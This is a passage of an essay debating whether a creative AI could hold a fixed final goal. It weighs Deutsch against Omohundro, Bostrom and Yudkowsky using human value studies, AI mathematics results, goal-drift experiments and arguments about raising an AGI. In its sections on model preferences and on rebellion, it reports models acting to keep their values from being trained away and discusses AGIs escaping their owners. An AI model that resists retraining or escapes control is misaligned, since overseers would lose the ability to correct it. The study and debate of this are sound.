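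Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave 270 people aged 20 to 28 the same questionnaire three times, four years apart. For each of ten values, the researchers calculated how closely people's rankings relative to one another matched their rankings four years later. A correlation of 1 would mean that the earlier scores predicted the later ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that they didn't help predict them. The correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four.

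This measure would miss a change that affected everyone equally, so the researchers also looked at average scores. As participants got older, achievement became less important to them, while power, concern for others, and the group of values that includes security and tradition became more important. Vecchione and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the ten values over time. For three quarters of the participants, the correlation between the first two rankings was above 0.45, and between the second and third it was above 0.61. The other quarter had lower correlations, either because their priorities had changed more or because they had answered less consistently.

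Younger people's values change too. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 465 high-school students four times between ages 15 and 18. On average, they came to care more about having power over other people and about protecting nature.

Four years is short compared with the periods that matter to Omohundro and Deutsch, and the figures are compatible with very different long-term results. Suppose the correlation is 0.77 over every four years, and each change is unrelated to the ones before it. After forty years the correlation will be 0.77 to the tenth power, or about 0.07, so a person's values at 25 will be almost useless for predicting their values at 65. Now suppose people's values never change, and the correlation is below 1 only because they answer questionnaires a little differently each time. The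 correlation will then still be 0.77 after forty years. The true forty-year figure is probably somewhere between these two.

Four longitudinal studies in *The Structure of Value Change* found that when people's values change, compatible values tend to rise or fall together, while conflicting values move in opposite directions. For example, someone who starts to care more about personal success tends to care relatively less about the welfare of others. One would expect this pattern if people have many competing aims, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom say they do. Deutsch would also expect it if people use some of their aims to criticise others.

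The questionnaires cannot show why anyone's values changed. People in their twenties may come to value security because they have thought about it, or because they now have a baby and a mortgage. The results do suggest that if people continually modify their objectives, as Deutsch says, they do so gradually. Over a few years, most people change how much weight they give their values but keep roughly the same order of priorities.

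### Refusing a desire and removing it

People can often refuse to act on a desire they cannot get rid of. Saint Augustine gave up sex in 386. About ten years later, he complained in his *Confessions* that sexual images still came to him in dreams, and that in his sleep he seemed to consent to them. He had changed his behavior, but he had only partly succeeded in changing his desires, as he wanted to.

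In 1944 and 1945 the physiologist Ancel Keys put 36 volunteers in Minnesota on about half their normal diet for 24 weeks, to learn how to help starving people in Europe. The men were conscientious objectors who believed in the purpose of the experiment. That belief was enough to keep most of them on the diet, but it did not make them want food any less. They lost about a quarter of their weight and became obsessed with food, and some took to reading cookbooks.

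The best evidence about removing desires comes from attempts to change sexual orientation, because many participants badly wanted to stop having the desire itself. In 2009 a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed 83 studies published between 1960 and 2007. Some of the earlier treatments used electric shocks or drugs that caused nausea. The task force found that lasting change was uncommon and that participants generally remained attracted to people of the same sex. Some learned to ignore their attractions or not to act on them, and some changed how they described themselves. Few of the studies were well designed, but the better ones gave little reason to think that the treatments worked. There was also evidence that the treatments could cause depression and suicidal thoughts. In 2016 the World Psychiatric Association said there was no sound scientific evidence that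 anyone could change a person's innate sexual orientation. Both bodies regard same-sex attraction as a normal part of human sexuality that needs no treatment.

Such desires can still change. The psychologist Lisa Diamond followed 79 lesbian, bisexual and unlabelled women for ten years, and about two thirds of them changed the label they used for their sexuality at least once. Many also reported shifts in their attractions. A desire that is locked, in the sense that the person cannot change it by trying, may therefore still change by itself.

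Deutsch could reply that people have failed to remove these desires only because they don't know how. He told Harris that anything the laws of nature don't forbid can be achieved with the right knowledge, and no known law forbids altering a desire. But he also said that people begin changing their inborn desires immediately, whereas the evidence suggests that ordinary thinking is often not enough to change them.

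Parachuting is a better case for Deutsch, because the fear does diminish. In 1967 the psychologists Walter Fenz and Seymour Epstein reported measuring parachutists' heart rate, breathing and sweating on the way up to a jump. In novices, these signs of fear kept rising until they were about to jump. In experienced jumpers, they peaked earlier and then fell. But the novices also knew that their parachutes would probably open. Similarly, visitors to a tall building can know that its glass floor will hold them and still be unable to step onto it. The experienced jumpers had learned from many jumps, so practice seems to have produced much of the reduction in fear that Deutsch attributes to understanding.

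People who have to live with a powerful machine would be safe enough if it stopped acting on a bad goal, even if it never stopped wanting to. Augustine's conduct improved long before his dreams did. But he could refuse one desire because he had others, including a strong desire to serve God. If the paperclip physicist wants only paperclips, it has no other desire that could lead it to refuse that one.

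### Commitments that people cannot bring themselves to abandon

Augustine wished that his desire would go away. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described people who are equally unable to give up an aim but don't want to be able to. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), he called their condition volitional necessity. A person in this condition cannot bring himself to will anything else, and he is also unwilling to try to overcome that unwillingness. Frankfurt's example is Martin Luther, who supposedly declared that he could do no other. Only how much he cared about his beliefs kept Luther from saying the words that would have satisfied his accusers.

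In a later essay, Frankfurt describes a mother who concludes, after careful thought, that she ought to give up her child for adoption. When the time comes, she finds that she can't do it, even though she hasn't changed her mind about the arguments. She may be relieved by this, whereas an addict who fails to quit is not.

The mother's commitment resembles a locked goal because she tried to act against it and failed. It also resembles a protected goal because her love for the child stopped her, and she is glad it did. Omohundro's chess robot is in a similar position.

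The robot keeps its goal because it calculates that it would win fewer games without it, but the mother keeps her child even though she had concluded, after deliberating, that she should not. If she wanted only what was best for the child, then by Omohundro's argument she would go ahead with the adoption. Perhaps she also wanted, more than she realised, to raise the child herself. If so, she resembles the people Bostrom describes, who do not know precisely what their goals are.

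Michael Faraday is a difficult case for the view that volitional necessity makes people uncreative, which would be good evidence for Deutsch if it were true. Faraday grew up among the Sandemanians, a small and strict Christian sect, and made his public confession of faith in 1821, when he was 29. Later that year he built what was in effect the first electric motor, and ten years later he discovered how a changing magnetic field produces a current. In 1844 his congregation expelled him for a few weeks. He could easily have left for good then, but he returned and remained a member until he died in 1867. Deutsch himself mentioned Faraday to Naval as someone a young person might want to be like.

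Faraday shows that an extremely creative person can keep a central purpose from childhood for a lifetime. This contradicts Deutsch if Deutsch means that creative people always eventually replace such purposes, but not if he means only that they can, since nobody knows what Faraday would have done if he had come to doubt his faith. Faraday's return in 1844 suggests a protected goal. Omohundro's argument requires only protected goals, and if the most creative people can have them, creativity alone is no reason to expect a machine to give up its goal. Faraday also loved physics and his wife, so he does not show what a mind with a single purpose would be like.

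Deutsch's own theory implies that locked aims are common in people today. He wrote in 1999 that behaviour most often passes from parent to child in a way that makes the child "lose the ability to think critically" about it and leaves the child unable to refrain from it. If that is right, almost every creative person has some aims that they cannot change by trying. Deutsch regards this as damage, and he would say that it makes people less creative about the aim's subject. But the damage does not seem to spread to the rest of their thinking, because many people with strict upbringings have done excellent science.

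### What one species can establish

Bostrom warns against drawing conclusions about all minds from human ones. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill may seem to have had very different minds, he writes, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. About eight billion people are alive, but they all inherited their minds from the same evolutionary process. If that process gave them many loosely connected desires, they will all tend to change their goals, whether or not creativity requires it.

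Totschnig agrees that people should not assume that machines will be like them. But he points out that human intelligence is the only general intelligence anyone knows, so it is hard to tell which of its features are peculiar to humans and which any general intelligence would have. Bostrom therefore cannot conclude from the human case that only humans can reconsider their goals.

Human beings are only one species, but they show that a general intelligence can have many aims and revise them. Faraday shows that it can also keep one of those aims for life while doing highly original work. A single creative person whose final goals were all locked would refute Deutsch's claim that creativity requires revisable goals, but no number of people who revised their goals could prove it, because another kind of mind might be different. Nobody seems to have only one final goal, so human beings also can't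 show whether a mind with only one is possible.

Deutsch uses celibacy and parachuting to illustrate his theory, and would not claim that such cases prove it. He follows Popper in thinking that any entity that creates explanations, human or artificial, must do so in fundamentally the same way, so the theory applies to every such mind if it is right. But the human cases fit the rival theory too, so they give little reason to prefer his.

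Deutsch was also less categorical with Harris than he is in his essays. Harris suggested that people could build a paperclip maximiser if they were stupid enough. Deutsch replied that a society's ways of correcting its errors might prevent it, but that there was "no fundamental reason why that can't happen", and that something like it had already happened many times. He did not say what he had in mind. He may have meant societies that devoted themselves to some destructive purpose. Such societies may well have been worse at solving problems than open ones, as his theory predicts, but many of them killed a great many people before they changed or collapsed.

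## What present AI systems show

Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude did not evolve as human minds did, so they might help show which traits are peculiar to people and which any creative mind would share. A model that created new explanations but could not change its final goal would be evidence against Deutsch's view, while one that found fault with its only final goal and dropped it would be evidence against Omohundro's and Bostrom's. Either finding would require knowing the model's final goal, which nobody can determine from how a company trained it.

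### Training objectives and goals

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a separate program gives the model some text, scores its prediction of the next word, and changes the numbers slightly to make good predictions more likely. At later stages, the program may score whole answers, for instance by checking the solution to a mathematical problem. The training objective is the rule for assigning the scores. The program uses this rule to adjust the model, but the finished model may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

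*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed that a program can learn a goal that differs from the objective it was trained on. The program played a video game in which a character earned a reward for reaching a coin, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the character usually ran past it to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had described the same behaviour throughout training, much as two descriptions picked out the same square in de Blanc's corridor, and the program had learned the second, which its trainers did not intend.

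A company that trains a model against one fixed test has not necessarily given it one fixed goal. Deutsch's critics therefore can't cite the test as an example of a permanent purpose in a clever machine, nor can his defenders assume that the model's only goal is a high score.

Deutsch does not regard present systems as AGIs. In a Cambridge talk summarised by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. He therefore needs to explain what would persuade him that a machine had become an AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him this in September 2025.

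### Quantum gravity and the choice of problems

Altman was speaking in Berlin when his host, the publisher Mathias Döpfner, surprised him by connecting him to Deutsch in Oxford, according to Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you*. Altman asked whether it would be enough to convince Deutsch if a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile quantum physics with Einstein's account of gravity. In the version of the question in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, the model could also tell the story of how it did so, including what problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on this one. Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

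Altman had specified that GPT-8 would still look like a language model. Deutsch did not dispute this, and he seems to have no objection to the machinery itself. In giving his reasons, he put more weight on the story than on the physics. The Decoder quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". In the same answer, he described human thinking as mainly choosing motivations, rather than mechanically turning them into actions as a program turns prompts into output.

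By this standard, a machine that found the theory because someone told it to look would have done something remarkable without showing that it was an AGI. The story would also have to be true. Language models learn from many accounts of how scientists made their discoveries, so a model could easily write a convincing account of a choice it never made. To check the story, people would need a record of the machine's instructions, what it worked on, and what it abandoned.

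The paperclip physicist might pass Altman's test. It could truthfully explain that it took up quantum gravity to find out how many paperclips could survive near a black hole, that it tried two approaches and dropped them, and that nobody had suggested the subject. It would have chosen the problem for its own reasons, even though it never chose to care about paperclips. If Deutsch also requires it to have chosen that goal, he is asking for more than Altman described, and no discovery in physics could demonstrate that it had.

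### Original mathematics under a fixed test

Several AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, though none has produced a theory of quantum gravity. Many of these problems are among the hundreds that Paul Erdős posed, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but Bloom pointed out that it had found existing solutions in the literature. Bloom has also complained that many of the problems AI systems did solve were obscure and needed only routine changes to known techniques.

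In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a more careful test. Bloom picked 68 open conjectures that he thought especially interesting and difficult, and a human who solved any one of them would get a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), every model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours to work. It has no internet access or human help, and must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

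Four of the five models that Epoch tried solved none of the 68 problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, then three more in further, less systematic attempts with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

One of the five was a problem from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious one. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections add up to the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős thought that the largest number in a set of n such numbers would always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For {3, 5, 6, 7}, the fraction is 7/16, or about 0.44, and the best previously known construction for large sets lowered it to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's idea by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set falls below it.

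Another of the five problems concerned colouring the points of a network so that joined points differ in colour. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even when two were very nearly enough for every finite part of it. The model disproved this by showing that three colours are enough for the whole network when its finite parts come close enough to needing only two. It succeeded in all six attempts. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) judged in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments.

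OpenAI made much larger claims a month later, on 6 October, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model had. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

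OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had ruined the argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI corrected 14 others, said its own audit had found the faults, and acknowledged publishing about half of the results without full verification.

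Many of the remaining proofs exist in Lean, which makes errors of logic very unlikely. But a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about an earlier batch of OpenAI's results. Epoch's test avoids this difficulty because Epoch and Bloom settled the formal statements beforehand. By 29 October, Epoch AI's running list, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), showed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them through the October release. The strongest evidence is therefore a few dozen hard results at most, and mathematicians may need years to judge the hundreds of others.

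### How far the mathematics counts against Deutsch

These results bear on Deutsch's premise that minds create explanations through a search with no predetermined objective and no criterion of success. Epoch had fixed both the question and the test before GPT-6 Astra began. The checking program can recognise a disproof of Erdős's conjecture, but it does not show how to construct one. The model constructed one using a sequence of matrices (square tables of numbers) with the required properties. It seems that a machine can aim at a preset test throughout and still find an idea that nobody working on the problem had found in some ninety years.

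Deutsch's defenders could reply that the ideas were not really new. Adamczewski and Bloom say that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, and that experts may need a long time to tell such a change from an important new idea. Experts who studied ten results that OpenAI released in August complained to Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. But people also solve most open problems by combining existing ideas, so disqualifying the machine for doing this would disqualify many mathematicians too.

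Another reply is that a proof need not explain anything. Lean will accept a million lines that no human can follow, and Deutsch defines creativity in terms of explanations. Bloom found it more natural to restate the disproof of the 1931 conjecture using lattices, which are regular grids of points, and he says that mathematicians have not yet fully understood the proofs. But he could describe the main idea of the argument about colours in a paragraph, and that idea gives a reason why the suspected network can't exist. Whatever the model understood, people could find an explanation in its output.

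The best reply is that Bloom chose the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and they quote a mathematician who finds it harder to discover the right intermediate statements than to prove them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction without relying on Deutsch's philosophy. He said in January 2026 that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one, and that AI systems were nowhere near being able to do this, however many Erdős problems they solved (transcribed in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*).

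Hassabis also proposes testing whether a model could rediscover relativity given only the evidence that Einstein had. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI*, thought in June that today's models probably could not. This test has an advantage over Altman's because researchers could try it by training a model only on texts written before 1905, without having to decide whether the model's account of its own motives was true. They would still have to word the question without hinting at the answer.

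If choosing problems is essential to creativity, the mathematical results do not refute Deutsch's premise, but they weaken his claim that a mind with an imposed purpose would be badly impaired. GPT-6 Astra did not choose its problems, yet it solved some that people had chosen to work on for years without success. A paperclip maximiser would need the same kind of ability, since it would mostly have to solve hard problems that arose from its purpose.

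Mathematics is also the subject in which a fixed purpose should do the least harm. A computer can check a proof with little computation, and the question stays the same while the machine works on it. Someone who wanted electricity in 1900 had no such way to check an idea and didn't know that uranium could be used to generate it. GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 of the 68 conjectures in the main test, and nobody knows whether a system that could choose its own problems would have done better.

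### Whether models keep the goals people give them

The mathematical results show what a model can do with an assigned aim, but not how firmly it holds one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. A model managing a portfolio in a simulated stock market was given a goal at the start, such as limiting the emissions of the companies it invested in. The simulation then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit. In a harder version, the model was first instructed to pursue a different goal for many steps, and then had to return to the original one.

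The researchers measured two kinds of drift. A model could make new trades that went against its goal, or it could fail to undo old ones, such as by keeping shares in a polluting company bought during the detour. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software performed best, keeping to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words. Every model tested drifted to some extent.

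Arike and colleagues also found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the text accumulated during the task. A model that keeps buying oil shares because it has been buying them has not found a fault in its goal of reducing emissions, so this kind of change doesn't support Deutsch's view. It doesn't fit Omohundro's account either, because an agent that cared about emissions would take steps to prevent such drift.

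Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the trading test in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) and found that newer models were steadier, mostly keeping to their goals even under pressure. But when the researchers started them off with the records of a weaker model that had already strayed from its goal, many of the newer models continued to stray. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted.

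Even perfect performance in such a test would not show that a model had a fixed final goal, because a model that faithfully reduces emissions would have pursued profit just as faithfully if instructed to. These experiments measure how reliably a model follows instructions over a long task. That reliability matters a great deal to users, but it reveals little about what the model would pursue without instructions.

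### Whether models have preferences of their own

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that come from training and not from instructions. In *Utility Engineering*, they gave models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which of the two they would prefer. They then looked for a utility function that would account for the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility varies. The predicted probability that the model chooses A over B is

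P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a quantity following the standard bell curve is below z. If A averages 2, B averages 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose A with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent of the time.

This formula described the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, and in the largest, the probability of finding one fell below 1 per cent. Omohundro predicted this trend, but it appeared without the competitive pressure he expected to cause it.

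Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, though probably no one at OpenAI wanted this. As models became more capable, their answers became more opposed to changes in their values. This resembles goal-content integrity, at least in their answers. But the researchers could retrain a model to give answers closer to the views of a simulated citizens' assembly, so people could still change its preferences.

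One difficulty with this evidence is that the models had to choose between the options they were given. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that small changes in the format of a question could greatly alter the values a model seemed to have. When they asked about the lives of people from different countries and let the model say it had no preference, it usually said so. A mother made to name a favourite child may give the same name every time, but this doesn't show that she would act on that choice, and the same applies to a model's consistent answers.

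A formula can also fit a model's answers well without showing what produces them. Models learn from text by people whose preferences are fairly consistent, and they may have become better at imitating that consistency. To show that a preference is a goal, researchers would have to find the model giving up something else to satisfy it when nobody had asked about it. A few models have provided some evidence of this kind by acting to keep their values from being trained away. This is the closest match so far to the behaviour Omohundro predicted, and it is hard to dismiss as an effect of using questionnaires.

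### Fixed, revisable or unsettled goals

The evidence best supports the view that present AI systems have no settled final goals, though training has given them some lasting tendencies that they occasionally protect. They therefore fit neither side's description well. The paperclip physicist brings one goal to every task, whereas a language model takes on a new aim whenever its instructions change, and its own preferences, so far as it has any, vary with the wording of the question.

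Those tendencies are stable partly because the numbers inside a model normally stay the same after training until its developer changes them. The model's reasoning in one conversation therefore doesn't change its goals in the next. Companies also train for particular tendencies, as Anthropic does with the constitution it has written for Claude. A model that keeps one of these tendencies for a year may never have had an opportunity to change it.

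Deutsch could say that he would expect this of machines that are not AGIs, because they have never chosen any goals and so have no settled ones. But a model that changes its aim in the trading test does so by slipping into a pattern, and these experiments were not designed to find a model that gave up its aim for a reason. Finding such a model would require a system that worked for months, remembered what it had learned, and was free to question its instructions. Researchers would then have to show that its reason for changing came from its own work and not from its training or something a user had said.

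The studies of drift and preferences mostly used models several generations older than GPT-6 Astra. Newer models drifted less when nothing misled them, and larger ones gave more consistent answers. If both trends continue, later systems may have goals definite enough that researchers can test whether the systems keep them.

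## Educating an artificial person or programming one

If later AI systems have goals definite enough to test, someone will have to decide how to give them those goals. Deutsch thinks people should raise an AGI much as they raise a child, and he supports this with four claims.

1. An AGI would be a person.
2. Making it pursue a goal that others had imposed on it would be slavery.
3. It would be entitled to rebel, and sooner or later some AGIs would.
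4. People will be safe from AGIs if AGIs have full human rights and belong to an open society.

He usually makes these claims together with his claim that a creative mind cannot have a fixed goal, but some of them could be true even if he is wrong about that.

### What survives if fixed goals are possible

Deutsch calls anything that can create explanations a person, because he thinks nobody could understand such a thing without concepts like morality and disobedience. In the conversation Walker published, Pinker objected that a machine might solve every kind of problem while feeling nothing. Deutsch replied with a thought experiment in which someone replaces a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. If the person's experience faded while the computation continued, experience would have to be something more than computation, which Deutsch rejects as dualism.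 Pinker thought that experience might depend on what a brain is made of, and that nobody could ever settle the question. Neither argued from what the machine would want, so Deutsch's claim about what counts as a person does not depend on whether goals can be fixed, unless he makes choosing one's own motives part of the definition.

The second claim does not depend on fixed goals being impossible either. If nobody could give a creative mind a permanent purpose, every attempt to enslave one that way would fail, so Deutsch's warning matters most if such attempts can succeed. But in the talk summarised by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he said that even trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery. He also told Naval that an AGI would be a slave if it did not own the computer it ran on, which could be true whatever its goals were.

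None of this applies to programs that are not people. Deutsch says that giving Siri humiliating tasks may be weird but does it no harm. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would like all robots to be programs that are not people. In *Robots should be slaves*, Bryson (2010) argues that a robot can be a servant without being a person, and explains that by "slaves" she means servants that people own. Pinker also prefers tools to artificial agents. Deutsch doesn't object to tools, but doubts that a tool could create the knowledge people would want from an AGI.

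The third claim combines a moral judgement with a prediction. Deutsch told Pinker that a slave revolt was the most plausible way for AGI to lead to disaster. Human slaves rebelled because slavery frustrated desires that their owners had not chosen and could not remove. A machine with a protected goal of serving its owner would have no such desires. The paperclip physicist might well fight its makers, but its aim would be to make more paperclips, so freeing it would not end the fight. If fixed goals are possible, Deutsch's prediction holds only for AGIs whose work conflicts with something they want.

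The fourth claim is weakened most. In the book that contains Deutsch's essay, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that robots could not make credible promises, because nobody could effectively punish something that can store copies of itself. Deutsch answers that a running copy needs hardware, which costs money, and that courts could fine an AGI as they fine people. Fines might restrain the paperclip physicist by leaving it less money for steel. But Deutsch adds that society could not work if people kept their promises mainly from fear of punishment, and the physicist would keep its promises only when breaking them would mean fewer paperclips. If it had full human rights, it could legally buy mines and factories until it was strong enough to ignore the courts. Rights would make people safe only if AGIs also came to care about other people, and Deutsch relies on their upbringing to make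 them care.

### The upbringing Deutsch recommends

Deutsch thinks a steady stream of rewards and punishments would be poison to an AGI, and that even testing it while it was being created might be immoral. Talking to Naval about children, he describes a better upbringing, which he summarises as "coercion off, not interaction off". Adults should keep thinking about what a child might want to know or need to be warned about, and offer that information without forcing anything on the child.

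He told Pinker that creating an AGI without giving it the means to join society would be a crime against both humanity and the AGI. He knows of no other way to keep such a mind from becoming immoral. He admits that no upbringing is foolproof, but estimates that at most about one in 100 million children grows up to be a serious danger to society. He thinks people could do even better with AGIs, because the makers would know they were doing something new and would not want their own society destroyed.

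The figure of one in 100 million is a guess about human beings. If it is right, about 80 of the eight billion people now alive are seriously dangerous, and they mostly have different aims and get in one another's way. A company that brought up one AGI badly and then made a million copies would have a million dangerous AGIs with the same aims. The cost of hardware, which Deutsch raises, would limit the number of copies, but they would still be just as alike.

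### The detached lever

Yudkowsky made the main objection to this method in a 2008 essay, *Detached Lever Fallacy*, on the website Read the Sequences. The title comes from a science fiction programme that someone had described to him. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, find the lever that controls this power, and carry the lever back to their own ship, where it works perfectly. A real lever is useless without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to raise an AI in a loving family make the same mistake, because kindness works on a child only through machinery inside the child.

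Yudkowsky compares this with an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. The cold triggers the growth, but the animal needs genes for growing the coat, sensing the cold and connecting the two. An animal that always has a thick coat needs only the genes for growing it. Similarly, children tend to return kindness for kindness because their ancestors evolved to do so. The same upbringing would not have this effect on a lizard. Children also don't simply absorb whatever surrounds them. He points out that children who grow up hearing a jumble of words with no proper grammar turn it into a language that has one. A paperclip maximiser raised by loving parents, he writes, would still be a paperclip maximiser when it grew up.

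The objection also counts against Deutsch's prediction of a revolt. People resent low status and being denied what they think they deserve, and Yudkowsky traces this resentment to the same evolved machinery. He doubts that programmers would write the code needed to produce a sullen teenager. An AI without that machinery might be as indifferent to slavery as to love. It could still have practical reasons to escape if its owners were preventing it from achieving something it wanted.

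The best reply is that general intelligence replaces much of this special machinery. A calculator that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply any two except 6 and 13. Likewise, a mind that can understand anything needs no separate mechanism for each custom it might learn. The lizard would learn nothing at college because it could not follow the lectures, but an AGI could follow them. Deutsch told Naval that learning is always a creative act by the learner, who has to guess what other people mean and correct the guesses. On that view, children do not passively absorb a culture, so an AGI does not need a mechanism for absorbing one.

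This explains how an AGI could find out what kindness is, but not why it would become kind. The paperclip physicist might understand its foster parents better than their own children did, and use that understanding to get steel from them. Deutsch would say it could criticise its own values and then adopt theirs, but EpistemicHope's objection applies here too, because nothing in its upbringing gives it anything to care about besides paperclips.

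Yudkowsky also concludes that making a machine unconditionally nice would be easier than making one that becomes nice when people treat it well. This follows for coats, but less clearly for things that builders can recognise without being able to define. Nobody has written down all the rules of English, yet programmers have built systems that learn it from examples. Language models have also learned many human responses to kindness and insults without anyone writing each one. But programmers still had to choose the training method and the examples, and a model that has learned how grateful people talk may not have learned to be grateful.

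### What a designer must choose first

A machine with no initial desires would have no reason to listen to its teachers or do anything else, so somebody has to choose its first goals or a process that will produce them. Deutsch accepts that babies have inborn desires, so he can object only to making a machine's first goals permanent.

The designer also has to choose how experience will affect the machine's goals. Suppose two machines start out curious and wanting to please their teachers. The first weighs these wishes against each other and may come to care about its teachers for their own sake. The second judges every change to its goals by how much approval it expects to receive. If a teacher says that honesty matters more than approval, the first machine might agree, while the second might say it agrees only to win approval. Even if their teachers treated them identically for years, the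 two machines could become very different adults.

The last choice is how much the machine can do while it is learning. Naval raised a version of this problem when he asked Deutsch about children who take dangerous drugs or make other mistakes they can't undo. Deutsch answered that these problems are notorious in societies that already allow adults to use force against children, so force does not seem to prevent them. That is a fair reply about teenagers. But most young children are too weak to do lasting harm to anyone else until they have learned a good deal, whereas an AGI might become powerful before it had learned much about other people.

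Deutsch doubts that this would happen suddenly. He told Pinker that an AGI would have to do experiments to improve its own hardware, and that these take time however fast it thinks. If he is right, its teachers would have longer to notice something going wrong. They would still need a way to stop it, which would mean coercing a person if it did not want to stop.

### Petersen's defence of designed servants

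A designer who has to choose an AGI's first desires might as well choose convenient ones. The philosopher Steve Petersen argued in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007) that it could be permissible to design robots that want to serve human ends. His *Designing People to Serve* develops the argument with an imaginary device, the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person to almost any specification at the press of a button.

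The first button combines a couple's DNA and produces an ordinary baby. Petersen thinks this is no worse than fertility treatments that people already accept. If it does not matter what a person is made of, a button that makes a robot with a human-like mind is no worse either. Other buttons make people who enjoy vegetables more than most of us do, love mathematics, or take great pleasure in making others happy, and the last ones make people who love doing laundry.

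Petersen argues that it is hard to say why we should stop before the laundry button, though many readers will want to. Evolution gave humans desires they did not choose, and could in principle produce people who loved helping others. If the Person-o-Matic made an exact duplicate of one of those people, it would be odd to call the original free and the duplicate a slave. Breeders designed Labrador retrievers to enjoy fetching, and the dogs themselves clearly want to fetch.

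The most natural objection is that the laundry worker has no autonomy. Petersen replies that the worker can reflect on its desires, as any person can, and might reason itself out of them, much as Gandhi could decide not to eat. He expects this to be about as rare as people reasoning themselves out of food and sex, but says it would be wrong to make the worker carry on if it happened. So Petersen is defending a strong initial desire that the worker is free to give up, and his argument does not cover a worker whose makers have locked its goal.

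Another objection is that washing clothes is a poor way to spend a life. Petersen answers that someone who loves laundry might try Shakespeare and still prefer laundry. Even if a sculptor's life would be better, the laundry worker could not have had it, because pressing the sculptor button would have created somebody else. This difficulty, called the non-identity problem, makes it hard to say whom the designer has wronged, although choosing to create the worse of two lives might still be wrong. Petersen argues that creating a worthwhile life can be permissible even when better ones are possible, since otherwise most people should not have children.

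Petersen also considers the worry that having willing servants would teach people to expect service from everyone. He replies that people can recognise that tastes differ, and do not assume that everyone likes haggis because some people do. This seems too optimistic, because liking haggis gives nobody power over anyone else. People who had grown up with servants who never said no might find it harder to notice when someone else wanted to refuse. Petersen sometimes feels that there is something "ethically fishy" about his conclusion, but he does not trust the feeling without a supporting argument.

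### Self-respect and the freedom to refuse

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, try to supply the argument, starting from the principle that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. Some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any relevant way, so they would deserve the same consideration. Schwitzgebel and Garza say people should design such AIs to appreciate their own value and to be free to explore values other than the ones their makers would choose.

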